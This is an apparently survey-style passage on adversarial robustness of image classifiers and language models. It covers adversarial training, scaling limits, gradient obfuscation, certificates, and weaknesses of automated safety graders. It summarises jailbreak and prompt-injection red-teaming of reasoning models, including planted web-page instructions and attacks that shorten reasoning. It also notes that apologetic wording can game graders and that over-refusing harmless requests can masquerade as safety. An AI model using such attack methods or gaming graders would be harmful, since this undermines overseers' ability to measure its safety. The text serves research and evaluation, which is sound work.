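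Models can also request information they already have. In one example from Du and colleagues, a model had to find x3 from three short equations followed by 25,000 blank spaces. It correctly wrote that x2 was 100, but two lines later it answered that x3 was impossible to determine because the value of x2 was missing. A test that rewarded any request for clarification would have given this answer credit.

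### The layout of a prompt

Some changes affect only the layout of a prompt, without changing the information in it. For example, a test question can begin with "Question:" or "QUESTION", and a colon or a line break can separate it from the answer. Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023), in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, tried many such layouts with the same questions. In the most extreme case across many tasks, the accuracy of Llama 2 13B differed by 76 points between the best layout and the worst. Such an extreme result from an old model is weak evidence of what a user of a current model would notice.

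Examples in a prompt can have a similar influence. Shi and colleagues found that showing Codex four worked examples instead of one raised its accuracy on ordinary problems from 60.3% to 66.3%, but slightly lowered it, from 70.8% to 69.4%, on the longer problems with an irrelevant sentence. A prompt tuned on ordinary problems may therefore be a poor choice for problems that contain irrelevant information.

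### Attack, inattention or misunderstanding

Of these failures, sensitivity to layout is closest to the original idea of an adversarial example. Changing the layout doesn't change the meaning, everyone agrees on the right answer, and a search through the permitted layouts will find the worst one. The main difference from the panda image is that a reader can see the change.

Distractors differ in how much their exact wording matters. Nobody chose the Shakespeare passages or the blank spaces for their effect on a model, and there is no reason to think another writer's prose would have done less harm. Those failures are ordinary limits of attention, much like a tired person's. The ten-word strings that Jia and Liang found by search worked because of their exact wording, so they belong with adversarial examples even though they are gibberish and in plain view. Look-alike documents are an intermediate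 case, because a web page written to mislead a search assistant would be an attack, but a page on a similar topic written in good faith would do some of the same damage by accident.

Ambiguous and incomplete instructions are failures of communication for which the user is partly responsible. Treating them as attacks could make a model worse. A model trained to ignore odd clauses in arithmetic problems would count all the kiwis and get 190, but it might also ignore the note about the three reviewed baskets and get the player's points wrong.

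## Do more data, larger models and longer reasoning bring robustness?

Training a language model to ignore irrelevant clauses is a loose form of adversarial training, the main defence for image classifiers. For images, "irrelevant" is precisely defined as any change within the perturbation budget, so a developer can search for the most harmful such change during training. This requires more computation and usually reduces accuracy on ordinary images.

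### Training on the worst allowed change

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, described adversarial training as one problem inside another, as in the formula given earlier. The inner problem is the attacker's, to find the allowed change that raises the loss most. The outer problem is the developer's, to find weights that keep even that loss low. In practice, a program works through the training images in small batches:

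1. It gives each image a random change within the budget.
2. It takes several small gradient steps that raise the loss. If a step pushes a brightness value past the limit, the program moves it back to the limit.
3. It updates the weights once, in the usual way, to lower the loss on the altered images.
4. It starts again with the next batch, because the worst changes for the old weights may not be the worst for the new ones.

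Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly for a deep network, so the search might find a mediocre change and miss a much worse one. Mądry and colleagues checked this by restarting the search from 100,000 random points around each of several test images. The searches found quite different changes, but all had about the same loss. A rare, much worse change could still exist, but a gradient-based search seems unlikely to find it. Their CIFAR-10 network kept 46% accuracy under the strongest attacks they tried, compared with roughly zero for an ordinary network.

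Most of the computation goes into the search. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024) reports that the usual recipe for CIFAR-10 takes ten gradient steps before each update, which makes an update require nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. The network also has to be larger, because its boundary must stay clear of every permitted version of each training image, and such a boundary can be much more complicated than one that only separates the images themselves. Clean accuracy falls because the network no longer uses patterns that predict the label well but are easy to reverse, like the faint measurement in the earlier two-measurement example.

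Adversarial training with a single gradient step takes much less compute, but the network may suddenly lose its resistance to stronger attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (2026) describes a fast method that failed in this way about half the time. With an added safeguard, the method succeeded in all four runs and gave a small CIFAR-10 network a robust accuracy of 50.45%. The only better result in the paper's comparison came from a multi-step method that takes several times as much compute.

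### The best image classifiers

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, tests robust image classifiers with a standard set of attacks. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 adversarially trained models on the leaderboard with ordinary classifiers. For each test, the table gives the clean and robust accuracy of the most robust model, then the average loss of clean accuracy across all the robust models, in percentage points. CIFAR-100 has images of the same size as CIFAR-10 but 100 classes.

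| Test and budget | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Best ordinary model | Average loss against the best ordinary model | Average loss against the same design |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L2 of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% | 99.50% | 7.7 | 4.0 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% | 12.0 | 7.9 |
| ImageNet, 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% | 17.9 | 8.5 |
| CIFAR-100, 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% | 29.5 | 14.0 |

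Even the best CIFAR-10 model at 8/255 makes about 64 errors per 1,000 unaltered images, while the best ordinary model makes five. The best ordinary models often use newer designs, so adversarial training accounts for only part of the difference. The last column removes this effect, but it covers only the models for which Bunzel found a published accuracy for exactly the same design.

For the other models, Bunzel used the accuracy of a similar design. Including them raises the average loss on CIFAR-100 from 14.0 to 17.5 points, but 17.5 is probably too high. For the most robust CIFAR-100 model, the comparison implies that an ordinary network of a similar design would score 95.34%, which is the paper's figure for that design on CIFAR-10, a much easier test.

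The most robust model at 8/255 combines two pieces of work. Bartoldson and colleagues trained a network to a robust accuracy of 73.71%, and Amini, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2024), in *MeanSparse*, raised this to 75.28% without retraining it. They ran the training images through the network once and recorded the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each internal feature. They then inserted a rule that acts on the feature's value a:

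output = μ if |a − μ| ≤ α·σ, and a otherwise.

Small variations around the mean carry little information, but an attacker can add many of them together, so the rule removes them. The researchers chose α so that clean accuracy hardly changed. The same method raised the records on the other three tests by 2.1 to 2.6 points. However, the rule's output is constant near the mean, so the gradient there is zero, and some of the gain may come from making harmful changes harder to find rather than from removing them.

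The leaderboard is also out of date. Its newest model dates from 2024, and it leaves out at least one stronger result. Zaremba and colleagues cite AdvXL, a 2024 project that adversarially trained a model with about a billion parameters on about five billion examples. The model reached 83.9% clean accuracy and 71% robust accuracy on ImageNet, which are 5 and almost 9 points higher than the scores of the leaderboard's best model. Much more adversarial training can therefore improve both scores, although AdvXL's clean accuracy is still 7 points below that of the best ordinary model.

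### How far scaling can go

The computer scientist Nicholas Carlini said in a 2024 talk that his field "wrote over 9,000 papers in ten years and got nowhere". Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 did rise from 46% to 75% between 2017 and 2024, but 75% is still a poor score for recognising ten kinds of object in tiny pictures.

To estimate how much further the same methods could go, Bartoldson and colleagues trained networks of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on between 5 million and 100 million artificial images. With perfectly realistic training images, their formula for the loss is

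L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E.

N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other letters are constants that they fitted to the results. A larger network shrinks the first term and more images shrink the second, but E stays at 0.48. Their record model took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations to train, and the formula predicts that 10²⁵ operations would still leave a loss of 0.53, almost all of it from E.

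They predict that accuracy will level off near 90%. Reaching human level would take about 10³⁰ operations, or 3,000 years on 25,000 of the leading AI chips of the time. Using the same computation more efficiently helps a little. One of their networks, with 79 million parameters, beat the previous 267-million-parameter record-holder by about one percentage point with the same training budget, because it was trained on more images.

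Invalid test images may account for part of the ceiling. Three members of the research team and GPT-4 labelled the 2,629 altered test images that the team's best model had misclassified. The people gave the original label about 64% of the time. Assuming they would label the other 7,371 images correctly, their overall accuracy would be about 90%, close to the predicted ceiling. The researchers judged 727 of the images invalid because too few of the four labellers recognised the original object. In 39% of those, most of the people saw the same wrong object as the network.

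People must still be able to recognize an adversarial example as its original class, so these 727 images don't qualify. Excluding them raises the network's robust accuracy from 73.71% to 79.49%, but leaves 1,902 images that people could generally recognize and the network could not. The agreement between the human score and the predicted ceiling is less impressive than it looks, because the three viewers worked on the project and the prediction extends the formula to about a billion times the computation of any network trained for the project. The attack also targeted the network, so the viewers' score doesn't measure how well people would resist changes designed to fool them.

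### Ordinary data is a different resource

Those experiments all used adversarial training. Most large image models learn from unaltered pictures, and adding more of these seems to improve robustness much less. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images. They used visibly altered test images, for example with geometric patterns laid over the picture, shifted colours or blur, as well as artistic versions of the same object.

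Models with ten times as much training data had an average attack success rate 3.2 points lower. But larger models usually get more data, and a formula that includes both gives data a far smaller role:

success rate (%) = 137.67 − 0.46 × log₁₀(images) − 12.53 × log₁₀(parameters).

According to this formula, training on a thousand times as many images would lower the attack success rate by about 1.4 percentage points, while tripling the model's size would lower it by about 6. The choice of images also seems to matter. The most robust model, DINOv2-G, was trained on 142 million selected images and had an attack success rate of 10.3%. Two models from another family were trained on 155 times as many images and only roughly matched it.

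The 36 models also differ in design and training method, so the formula can't isolate the effect of size with much confidence. The researchers didn't search for the worst change to each image either. Size gives much less protection against small computed changes. McDonald and colleagues tested two large models that read images, using pictures that other researchers had altered by up to 16/255 to fool different models. Accuracy fell from 57.0% on the original pictures to 13.0% for Qwen-2.5-VL-72B, and from 63.5% to 27.0% for Llama-3.2-Vision-90B. A much smaller model with heavy adversarial training scored 62.0% on both sets, though it chose from 30 possible answers instead of 1,000.

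The image-and-caption model CLIP learned from a massive collection of pictures, yet Salvatore and colleagues found that the images it matches strongly to "a photo of a cat" vary in about 2,650 of 3,072 dimensions, while real photographs of cats vary in about 10.

### Larger language models

Researchers can test the effect of size separately in text classifiers, because developers publish language models in many sizes that share a design and training data. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) took models with 7.6 million to 14 billion parameters and trained them for tasks such as spotting spam and judging whether a film review is positive. They then had a program search for a short string of tokens that would cause an error when added to the text.

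Larger models were sometimes harder to fool, but not reliably. On film reviews, the attack succeeded almost every time against the smallest model in one family and less than 20% of the time against the largest. In spam detection, it succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. When models had to compare the lengths of two words, size made no clear difference.

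Adversarial training worked at every model size. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked 200 more examples and then trained the model on a mixture of attacked and ordinary text. On several tasks, the attack success rate fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds, and with more rounds it fell below 5%. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation to reach the same robustness. Accuracy on ordinary text usually stayed the same or improved, unlike with images. This may be partly because the added string leaves the original text intact, so the model can learn to ignore the string without losing anything useful.

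The protection was narrower than these figures suggest. The models had trained on strings at the end of the text. When Howe and colleagues moved the string to a point 90% of the way through, the larger models kept most of their resistance and the smaller ones kept less. When they put it at the beginning, no model resisted it reliably. In the study by Zimmerli and colleagues, training image models on geometric patterns similarly protected them against new shapes but not against new colours.

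Howe and colleagues also compared the two sides' costs. To hold the attack success rate at 2%, the attacker's computation has to grow as

attack computation ∝ (adversarial training computation)^s, with s below 1.

If s were 0.5, for example, doubling the training compute would raise the compute an attacker needs by only 41%, so an attacker who also doubled their compute would succeed more often than before. Attackers had this advantage at every model size tested. But attacks on larger models took more compute to begin with, and if that trend continued, attacking would eventually take more compute than defending. The comparison may understate the defender's position, because a developer trains the model once, while this attacker has to search again for each message. On the other hand, it assumes the developer knows which attack is coming.

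### When longer reasoning helps

Those text classifiers answered without written reasoning. Zaremba and colleagues tested whether reasoning adds protection by varying how long OpenAI's o1 models reasoned about the same input. In one experiment, 40 people tried to make o1-preview break its content rules without knowing how long it would reason. The testers also took attacks that had succeeded at one reasoning level and tried them at the others.

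| Reasoning level | Attacks from other levels that also worked | Average attempts per successful attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (shortest) | 36% | 11.0 |
| 2 | 30% | 16.8 |
| 3 | 21% | 15.6 |
| 4 | 20% | 15.9 |
| 5 (longest) | 19% | 22.6 |

People needed about twice as many attempts to defeat the longest setting as the shortest, but they still defeated it. Each level had only 20 successful attacks, so the differences between the middle levels mean little.

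Reasoning helped most when the rules were clear and a checker could easily recognise a failure. For instance, when researchers planted instructions in a web page that the model had to read, longer reasoning cut the attack's success rate to zero in most settings. It also helped against 35 known ways of disguising harmful requests.

Longer reasoning did not help against a program that kept rewriting a harmful request until it got a useful answer. The rewrites often removed the harmful purpose and left a request for general information, which the model's rules may allow. Zaremba and colleagues therefore attribute the failure to a mismatch between those rules and the automated grader, which compared the answer with the original request. That explanation is reasonable, since answering a permitted question is not an error. But a person with bad intentions could still use the answer, and more reasoning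 can't prevent that if the rules permit the answer.

More reasoning can also make an attack work better at first. In one test, the attacker wanted the model to answer arithmetic problems with seven times the correct result. The attack failed when the model reasoned very little, because it couldn't do the extra multiplication. The attack succeeded more often with somewhat more reasoning, but its success rate fell towards zero as reasoning increased further. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. One such attempt worked much better on o1-mini than on the stronger o1-preview, and the researchers suggest that a monitor could flag unusually short reasoning. Wu and colleagues found that exposing the reasoning steps can also make a model easier to attack.

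Images remained difficult. The altered pictures that fooled the large Qwen and Llama models also fooled an image-reading version of o1 46% of the time, and the longest reasoning only reduced this to 39%. McDonald and colleagues think that a model can't apply a rule to an input it has already misperceived. They tested this with three related models by repeating an instruction to trust a written description over the picture. Repetition is a crude substitute for reasoning, but like reasoning it adds computation in favour of the rule.

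At a very large budget of 64/255, a white-box attacker needed about 6 gradient steps to fool the ordinary model, and five repetitions of the instruction raised this only to about 7. For the model with heavy adversarial training, the repetitions raised the step count from 25 to 63. A model with light adversarial training gained little at that budget, but at 16/255 its count rose from 19 to 27. The extra computation therefore helped more when the altered pictures were closer to those the model had trained on.

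Step-by-step reasoning can also recover some of the accuracy lost to adversarial training. The model with heavy adversarial training recognised 72.5% of the original pictures when it used reasoning, compared with 69.5% for the ordinary model without reasoning. The ordinary model reached 82.0% with reasoning.

The o1 models date from 2024, and newer results generally measure whole systems. As described earlier, the UK AI Security Institute and Franco measured resistance in recent systems. That resistance reflects both safety training and reasoning, as well as separate filters in the systems the institute tested, so it doesn't show how much reasoning contributed.

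### What filters add and what they cost

An input filter checks a request before the main model answers it, and an output filter checks the answer before the user receives it. If the main model wrongly answers 5% of attacks and a filter misses 10% of those answers, 0.5% of attacks get through. That calculation assumes the two fail independently, but an attacker can look for an input that defeats both. For example, Howe and colleagues built a filter that rejects improbable strings of text. In a random sample, one of their attacks got past this filter because the attack builds its string from tokens to which a language model assigns high probability.

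Adding more filters tends to produce more false alarms. The group of seven spam models described earlier, which flagged a message if any one of them did, stopped 13.9% of legitimate messages. When attacks are rare, even a much better filter can stop far more harmless requests than harmful ones. If 100 of a million requests are harmful and a filter wrongly flags 1% of the rest, it will stop about 10,000 harmless requests to catch at most 100 harmful ones. A service might send flagged requests for a second check instead of refusing them, but that takes time and computation.

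A small filter takes little compute and can be almost as accurate as a large one on ordinary input. In tests by Howe and colleagues, the smallest spam classifier was right at least 98.0% of the time on unaltered email, and one about 1,500 times as large was right at least 99.0% of the time. The benefit of a larger filter would have to come from resisting attacks, which size alone doesn't guarantee. Some checks are slow for reasons other than model size. For example, the emulator in the malware filter described earlier brought the average time per file to at least four seconds.

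### Does ability do the work?

According to the growing-ability view, robustness should improve as models get better at their ordinary tasks. Longer reasoning is the best evidence for this, since it improves ordinary performance and also defeats many attacks that nobody had trained the model to resist. Results on images count against the view, because models with tens of billions of parameters fail on changes that a small adversarially trained model withstands. Comparisons between language models also count against it. Zaremba and colleagues cite a study in which models pretrained with more computation did worse on tests of harmful requests, and the UK AI Security Institute found almost no relation between general ability and resistance to attack.

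Deliberate defences seem to work better in more capable models. Larger models learn from fewer attacked examples and generalise to more variations, and extra reasoning protects a model more if it has had adversarial training. Results from the Qwen2.5 family fit this account. Among its safety-trained chat models, the larger ones refused harmful requests more reliably under attack. When Howe and colleagues turned models from the same family into spam filters without any such training, the larger ones were no more robust than the smaller ones.

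## What can a robustness test show?

The comparisons between models in the previous section are only as reliable as the attacks used to make them. When an attack finds no harmful change to an input, there may be none, or the attack may have been too weak to find one.

### Sampling error and weak searches

Suppose a tester attacks 1,000 images within a fixed budget and the classifier still gets 700 of them right. Its measured robust accuracy is 70%. If the images are a random sample from a larger collection, the usual 95% margin of error is

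1.96 × √(0.7 × 0.3 / 1,000) ≈ 0.028,

or about 2.8 points either way. The margin covers only what the same search would find on the rest of the collection. Attacking 100,000 images would shrink it to about 0.3 points, but that would reveal nothing about a better search. If a better search fools the classifier on 250 of the 700 surviving images, robust accuracy is at most 45%, far outside the margin. The 70% is an upper bound, and no calculation from the test's own results can show how far it is above the truth.

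Random trials show even less. Suppose a tester makes 300 random changes to one image and the classifier is right every time. If random changes caused an error with probability p, the chance of 300 correct answers in a row would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is 5% when p is about 1%. The tester can therefore be 95% confident that random changes cause errors less than about 1% of the time, but the worst change may still fool the classifier easily. In the linear toy case with 3,072 inputs, the aligned change fooled a model that gave the right class a 60% probability. A random change would have needed more than 23 times its typical effect to do the same, which is too unlikely to expect even in 300 billion trials.

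### Defences that hide the gradient

Most searches follow the gradient, so a defence can defeat them by making the gradient useless without fixing the classifier's errors. In a classifier with two classes, the gradient of the usual loss is proportional to the probability of the wrong class. If the right class scores 5 higher than the wrong one, that probability is 1/(1 + e⁵), or about 0.7%. Multiplying every score by 100 doesn't change the classifier's answer to any possible image, including the adversarial ones, but it lowers that probability to about 10⁻²¹⁷. The smallest positive value in the number format that most networks use is about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores the gradient as zero and the search has no direction to follow.

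A network can end up with zero gradients by accident. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports this in networks trained to read marks on ballots. The networks were so confident in their answers that rounding reduced their gradients to zero, and standard attacks made them look more robust than they were.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from a leading conference that claimed white-box robustness without a proof. Seven relied on unusable gradients. Some included a step with no proper slope, some changed the image at random so that the gradient differed each time, and some ran so many calculations in a row that the gradient shrank to nothing or exploded. An attacker can get around each of these, for example by replacing the step that has no proper slope with a smooth approximation, or by averaging the gradient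 over many random draws. Such methods cut the accuracy of six defences to between 0% and 9%, and of the seventh to 55%. The adversarial training described by Mądry and colleagues did not rely on unusable gradients, and its published results held up.

Researchers responded by testing new defences with adaptive attacks, which are designed with knowledge of the defence. According to Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, the share of defences tested this way rose from almost none in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. But they selected 13 recent defences built on different ideas and got past every one, even though almost all had already been tested with adaptive attacks.

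The original testers had often reused an attack that broke an earlier defence, without adapting it to the new one. Others had searched for inputs that maximised a quantity that did not reliably correspond to errors, so even a perfect search could have failed. The attacks that worked were simpler than those in the original papers and used only well-known tools. Tramèr and colleagues do not conclude that the ideas behind the 13 defences are worthless, but several defences meant to strengthen adversarial training made it less robust.

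### A standard set of searches

Skilled attackers are scarce, so a standard test is useful even if it misses some weaknesses. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four searches into AutoAttack, which needs no tuning for each defence. An image counts as safe only if all four searches fail. Two of them follow the gradient and adjust their own step size. One uses the usual loss, and the other uses a ratio of differences between scores, which stays the same if all the scores are multiplied by 100. The third search looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and the fourth tries random changes without using the gradient.

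The table gives the accuracy of three CIFAR-10 classifiers under each search, with a limit of about 8/255.

| Defence | Accuracy in the original paper | Usual loss | Ratio of scores | Smallest change | No gradient | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with extra data | 62.5% | 61.74% | 59.54% | 60.12% | 66.63% | 59.53% |
| A new loss function for training | 31.4% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
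| Keeping only the largest values in each layer | 52.4% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

A tester who ran only the search in the third column would have reported a robust accuracy of 89.48% for the second classifier, about four points below its clean accuracy. Its true robust accuracy is zero. In the third classifier, tiny changes to the image switch different internal values on and off, so the gradient changes abruptly. The search that ignores the gradient worked best against this classifier, while the search for the smallest change caused no new errors.

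Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on 49 classifiers with no random component. It gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported for all but one of them, and more than 10 points lower for 13. They recommend it as the minimum test for a new defence, to be followed by others. The RobustBench leaderboard uses AutoAttack and, according to *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022), also lists the best known accuracy for each defence. Some later attacks are stronger. Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026) cites one that beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended models.

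A fixed test also becomes less informative as people optimise for it. A developer who trains many versions of a network and publishes the one with the best AutoAttack score has partly selected for resistance to the four attacks it contains. Tramèr and colleagues make the related argument that adaptive attacks cannot be automated, because no single strategy would have worked on all 13 defences.

### Warning signs

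Some results are impossible if a search is working properly, so they suggest that the gradient is misleading. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single gradient step succeeds more often than many small steps.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- Some attacks fail even with no limit on the change, when the attacker could simply replace the picture.
- Random trials find errors that the gradient search missed.
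- Raising the perturbation budget does not raise the success rate.

Researchers began to assume that a defence with none of these signs was free of gradient obfuscation. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022), in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security*, object that the signs do not cover every case, so their absence does not rule it out. Athalye and colleagues had already made the same point themselves.

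Automated tools now run similar checks. Talluri's AUTO-ART computes three signals: the average size of the gradient, the gap between white-box and black-box results, and how much the gradient changes with a little noise in the input. It warns the user if at least two pass a threshold. Talluri reports that it detected 92% of 12 known cases of misleading gradients, but he chose the first signal's threshold to reach that rate on the same 12 cases. That signal is also odd because it fires when the gradient is large, whereas the ballot readers had gradients of zero.

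The gradient-size signal flagged the two least robust of ten leaderboard models. At least one of these looks like a false alarm. Croce and Hein had tested what appears to be the same model, and their gradient searches left it with 43–46% accuracy, compared with 53% for the gradient-free search. One would expect the gradient searches to lower accuracy further if the model's gradient works.

*When Normalization Selects the Sign* (2026), a paper on quantum attention models, is stricter in principle. It allows a claim of robustness only if the model passes four checks, which resemble the warning signs above. All 50 rows of its results passed, but the tests used one example per row, and one of the checks could hardly fail. That check required the attack's loss to rise or stay level as the budget grew, and the paper counted every change found at a small budget as available at the larger ones, which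 guarantees that result. The paper also reports that the loss broke this pattern in 5 of 40 distinct cases when each budget was searched separately, which is more informative than the passes.

### What a certificate guarantees

A certificate is a proof that no change within some limit can alter the classifier's answer. It gives a lower bound on robust accuracy, while an attack gives an upper bound, and the two bounds are occasionally close. Among the digit classifiers that Croce and Hein tested, the most robust had a proven accuracy of at least 93.32% for changes of up to 0.3 per pixel. Its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so its true robust accuracy lies between those two figures.

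Most such proofs work only for small networks. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found a way to certify large ones by changing how they answer. The system adds random noise to the image many times, has an ordinary classifier label each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. Let σ be the standard deviation of the noise, p₁ the probability of the most common label and p₂ the probability of the runner-up. No change with an L2 size below

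R = (σ/2) × (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result of the vote. As in the formula of Ford and colleagues, Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5, p₁ = 0.9 and p₂ = 0.1,

R = 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) ≈ 0.64.

The proof covers every classifier that could have produced those probabilities. The most vulnerable of these is a linear one whose flat boundary is perpendicular to the direction in which the attacker moves the image. If the attacker moves the image a distance d towards that boundary, the share of noisy copies with the original label falls from 90% to Φ(1.28 − d/0.5), where Φ reverses the conversion. The share stays above one half until d reaches 0.64. With any other classifier that has the same probabilities, at least as many copies keep the original label, so the proof holds regardless of how the network works internally. Cohen and colleagues also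 proved that the formula cannot be improved without further information about the classifier.

Nobody can compute the two probabilities exactly for a neural network, so the system estimates them from a random sample, and the certificate holds with a chosen level of confidence. If 300 noisy copies all get the label "cat", we can be 95% confident that at least about 99% of all such copies would. With σ = 0.5, the certified distance is then 0.5 × 2.33 ≈ 1.16. The guarantee covers only the vote, so the underlying classifier may still be as easy to fool as before.

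The guarantee lowers accuracy, because classifiers are less accurate on very noisy images. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images against changes with an L2 size of up to 0.5, using a system that got 67% of unaltered images right. For changes of up to 3.0, they certified 12%, and accuracy on unaltered images fell to 44%. The leaderboard's ImageNet limit of 4/255 allows changes with an L2 size of about 6.1, roughly twice as large.

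Certificates can also be wrong for mundane reasons. Talluri cites a study that found bugs in three established programs for verifying neural networks.

### Distance and meaning

A distance of 0.64 is easy to interpret for a CIFAR-10 image. Spread evenly, it changes each brightness value by just under 3/255, and the picture still shows the same thing. In text, a small change doesn't reliably preserve meaning. "Pay the invoice" and "Don't pay the invoice" differ by one word but ask for opposite things, while "Settle the bill" means the same as the first but shares only the word "the" with it. A certificate that covered every one-word change would wrongly require the model to treat the first two alike. Measuring distance between token vectors doesn't solve this, because equal distances don't necessarily correspond to equal differences in meaning.

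Distance can be misleading for images too. In *Beyond Standard Benchmarks*, Jia, MaungMaung and colleagues (2026) tested versions of CLIP adversarially trained to resist small pixel changes. These versions scored 34.17% on unaltered but difficult photographs and 31.6% on photographs of objects with a misleading word attached, both lower than ordinary CLIP. Resistance to small pixel changes had not made them better at handling changes that people easily ignore.

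### Testing a language model

Without a useful measure of distance between texts, someone testing a language model has to choose a list of permitted changes, and the result covers only that list. As with the spam filters, success on one kind of change may not carry over to another. Some lists are too permissive to be informative. Rando and colleagues give the example of asking a model to repeat harmful text the attacker has already written, which reveals no new weakness.

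The tester then has to check that the changes preserve the right answer. Suppose accuracy falls from 90% to 80% after someone rewrites 1,000 questions, and the rewriting accidentally changed the right answer to 60 of them. Errors in the test may then account for up to six of the ten points lost. People can check for such errors by answering the altered questions themselves, but a model used as the checker may share the tested model's mistakes, as the disputed arithmetic clauses showed.

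Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so a model can answer the same question correctly once and incorrectly the next time. An attack that tries many variants of a question will pick up some of these chance errors. *Toward Automated Robustness Evaluation of Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) describes two good controls for this. The researchers asked each original question as many times as the attack had asked its variants, and the attack still produced more failures. They also took the variants that had caused errors and ran each one five more times, and accuracy on them stayed low.

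An attacker can repeat a harmful request, so a test can fairly count repeated tries. *Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that one attack on Llama 3.1 8B succeeded on 12% of requests with one sampled answer per request and 36% with 50. If every request had the same independent 12% chance of success on each try, at least one of 50 tries would have succeeded for 99.8% of requests. Some requests must therefore be much more likely to succeed than others, which an average over single tries doesn't show.

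### Who grades the answers?

More tries also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. Suppose an automated grader wrongly flags one harmless answer in 1,000. Even against a model that never gave a harmful answer, an attack that tries each request 10,000 times would produce about ten false alarms per request, and would appear to succeed on nearly every request.

Something like this seems to happen in practice. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) collected human labels for 6,642 answers that language models gave under five kinds of attack. On a sample that was half harmful and half harmless, four widely used graders did only slightly better than chance on average. One of the attacks makes up to 10,000 tries per request and keeps the answer most likely to count as harmful. In one comparison, this attack had the highest success rate before the researchers corrected for false alarms and the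 lowest afterward.

The near-chance result covers only answers that another automated grader had already flagged as harmful, because people labelled no others. This left out easy cases such as plain refusals, so the result does not show that graders are useless in general. But the flagged answers are the ones a published success rate counts. Adding graders did not solve the problem, because they were sometimes unanimously wrong. Requiring several flagged answers per request before declaring success did help. Accuracy also rose to 70% on the 41 requests that the graders judged most accurately, though some of that gain comes from picking the easiest requests.

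Graders can also miss harmful answers, as one did in the multilingual tests. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) found in *Know Thy Judge* that changing only the style of the answers could raise the share of harmful ones that a grader missed by up to 24 percentage points. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) asked graders which of two sources was safer and found that apologetic wording alone could shift their preferences by up to 98%. A developer could therefore improve a model's score by training it to apologise. Panels of graders were less sensitive to such wording, but it still affected them.

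In *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026) told 13 graders exactly what counted as unsafe. The graders rarely changed their verdicts when the definition departed from what they had already learned. A hospital and a children's game would therefore get much the same grades, even if they needed different rules.

Rando and colleagues also point out that a defence will score almost perfectly, whether or not it works, if it filters answers with a model similar to the grader. The filter will block the answers the grader would have flagged and let through those the grader would have missed.

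### Refusing harmless requests

A model that refuses everything has an attack success rate of zero. A safety test therefore also needs harmless requests, for the same reason that researchers measure an image classifier's clean accuracy. Some of these requests, such as asking how to kill a frozen program, should resemble harmful ones. If a defence cuts attack success from 20% to 5% but raises refusals of such requests from 2% to 30%, the model may only have become more likely to refuse anything containing certain words.

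A defence can make a language model worse in ways other than causing refusals. An image classifier has one task and one test set, but people use a language model for almost anything, and Rando and colleagues point out that no fixed set of questions can show that a defence has left the model's other abilities intact.

### Is the attacker's cost enough?

Rando and colleagues argue that these difficulties make robustness harder to evaluate than it was for image classifiers. Companies also update their models without notice and add filters that outsiders cannot inspect, so a researcher who repeats a test a month later may be testing a different system.

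A practical reply is that it is enough to measure how much time, money or skill an attack takes and keep raising that amount, without proving that no attack exists. Dalvi and colleagues treated spam this way, and the UK AI Security Institute compared two systems by the hours an expert needed to attack them. Rando and colleagues discuss a similar view, that layers of defence may be sufficient if they make failures rare. They grant that such layers have clearly protected users, but object that complicated and secret systems prevent thorough testing, and that rare successful attacks matter more as models become more capable.

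Judging a defense by the effort needed to break it is convincing for spam, where an attacker profits only by sending many messages and the filter's owner can see them and retrain the filter. It is less convincing where a single harmful answer could do lasting damage. The effort measured in a test is also only an upper bound on the effort an attack requires, just as measured robust accuracy is an upper bound on true robust accuracy. If an expert needed seven hours to get past a system's safeguards, someone with a better idea might need one hour, and anyone who copies the working attack needs almost no time.

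Whether cost is enough also depends on the purpose of the test. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists defending a system against attackers and measuring the gap between machine and human decisions as separate reasons to study robustness. Cost is a sensible measure for the first purpose. For the second, Rando and colleagues recommend narrow, exactly defined problems, like those set by the pixel limit for images. A test for language models might allow only a fixed number of added words or a bounded edit to a sentence. Few real attackers would keep to such a rule, but researchers could use it to tell whether one defence was better than another.
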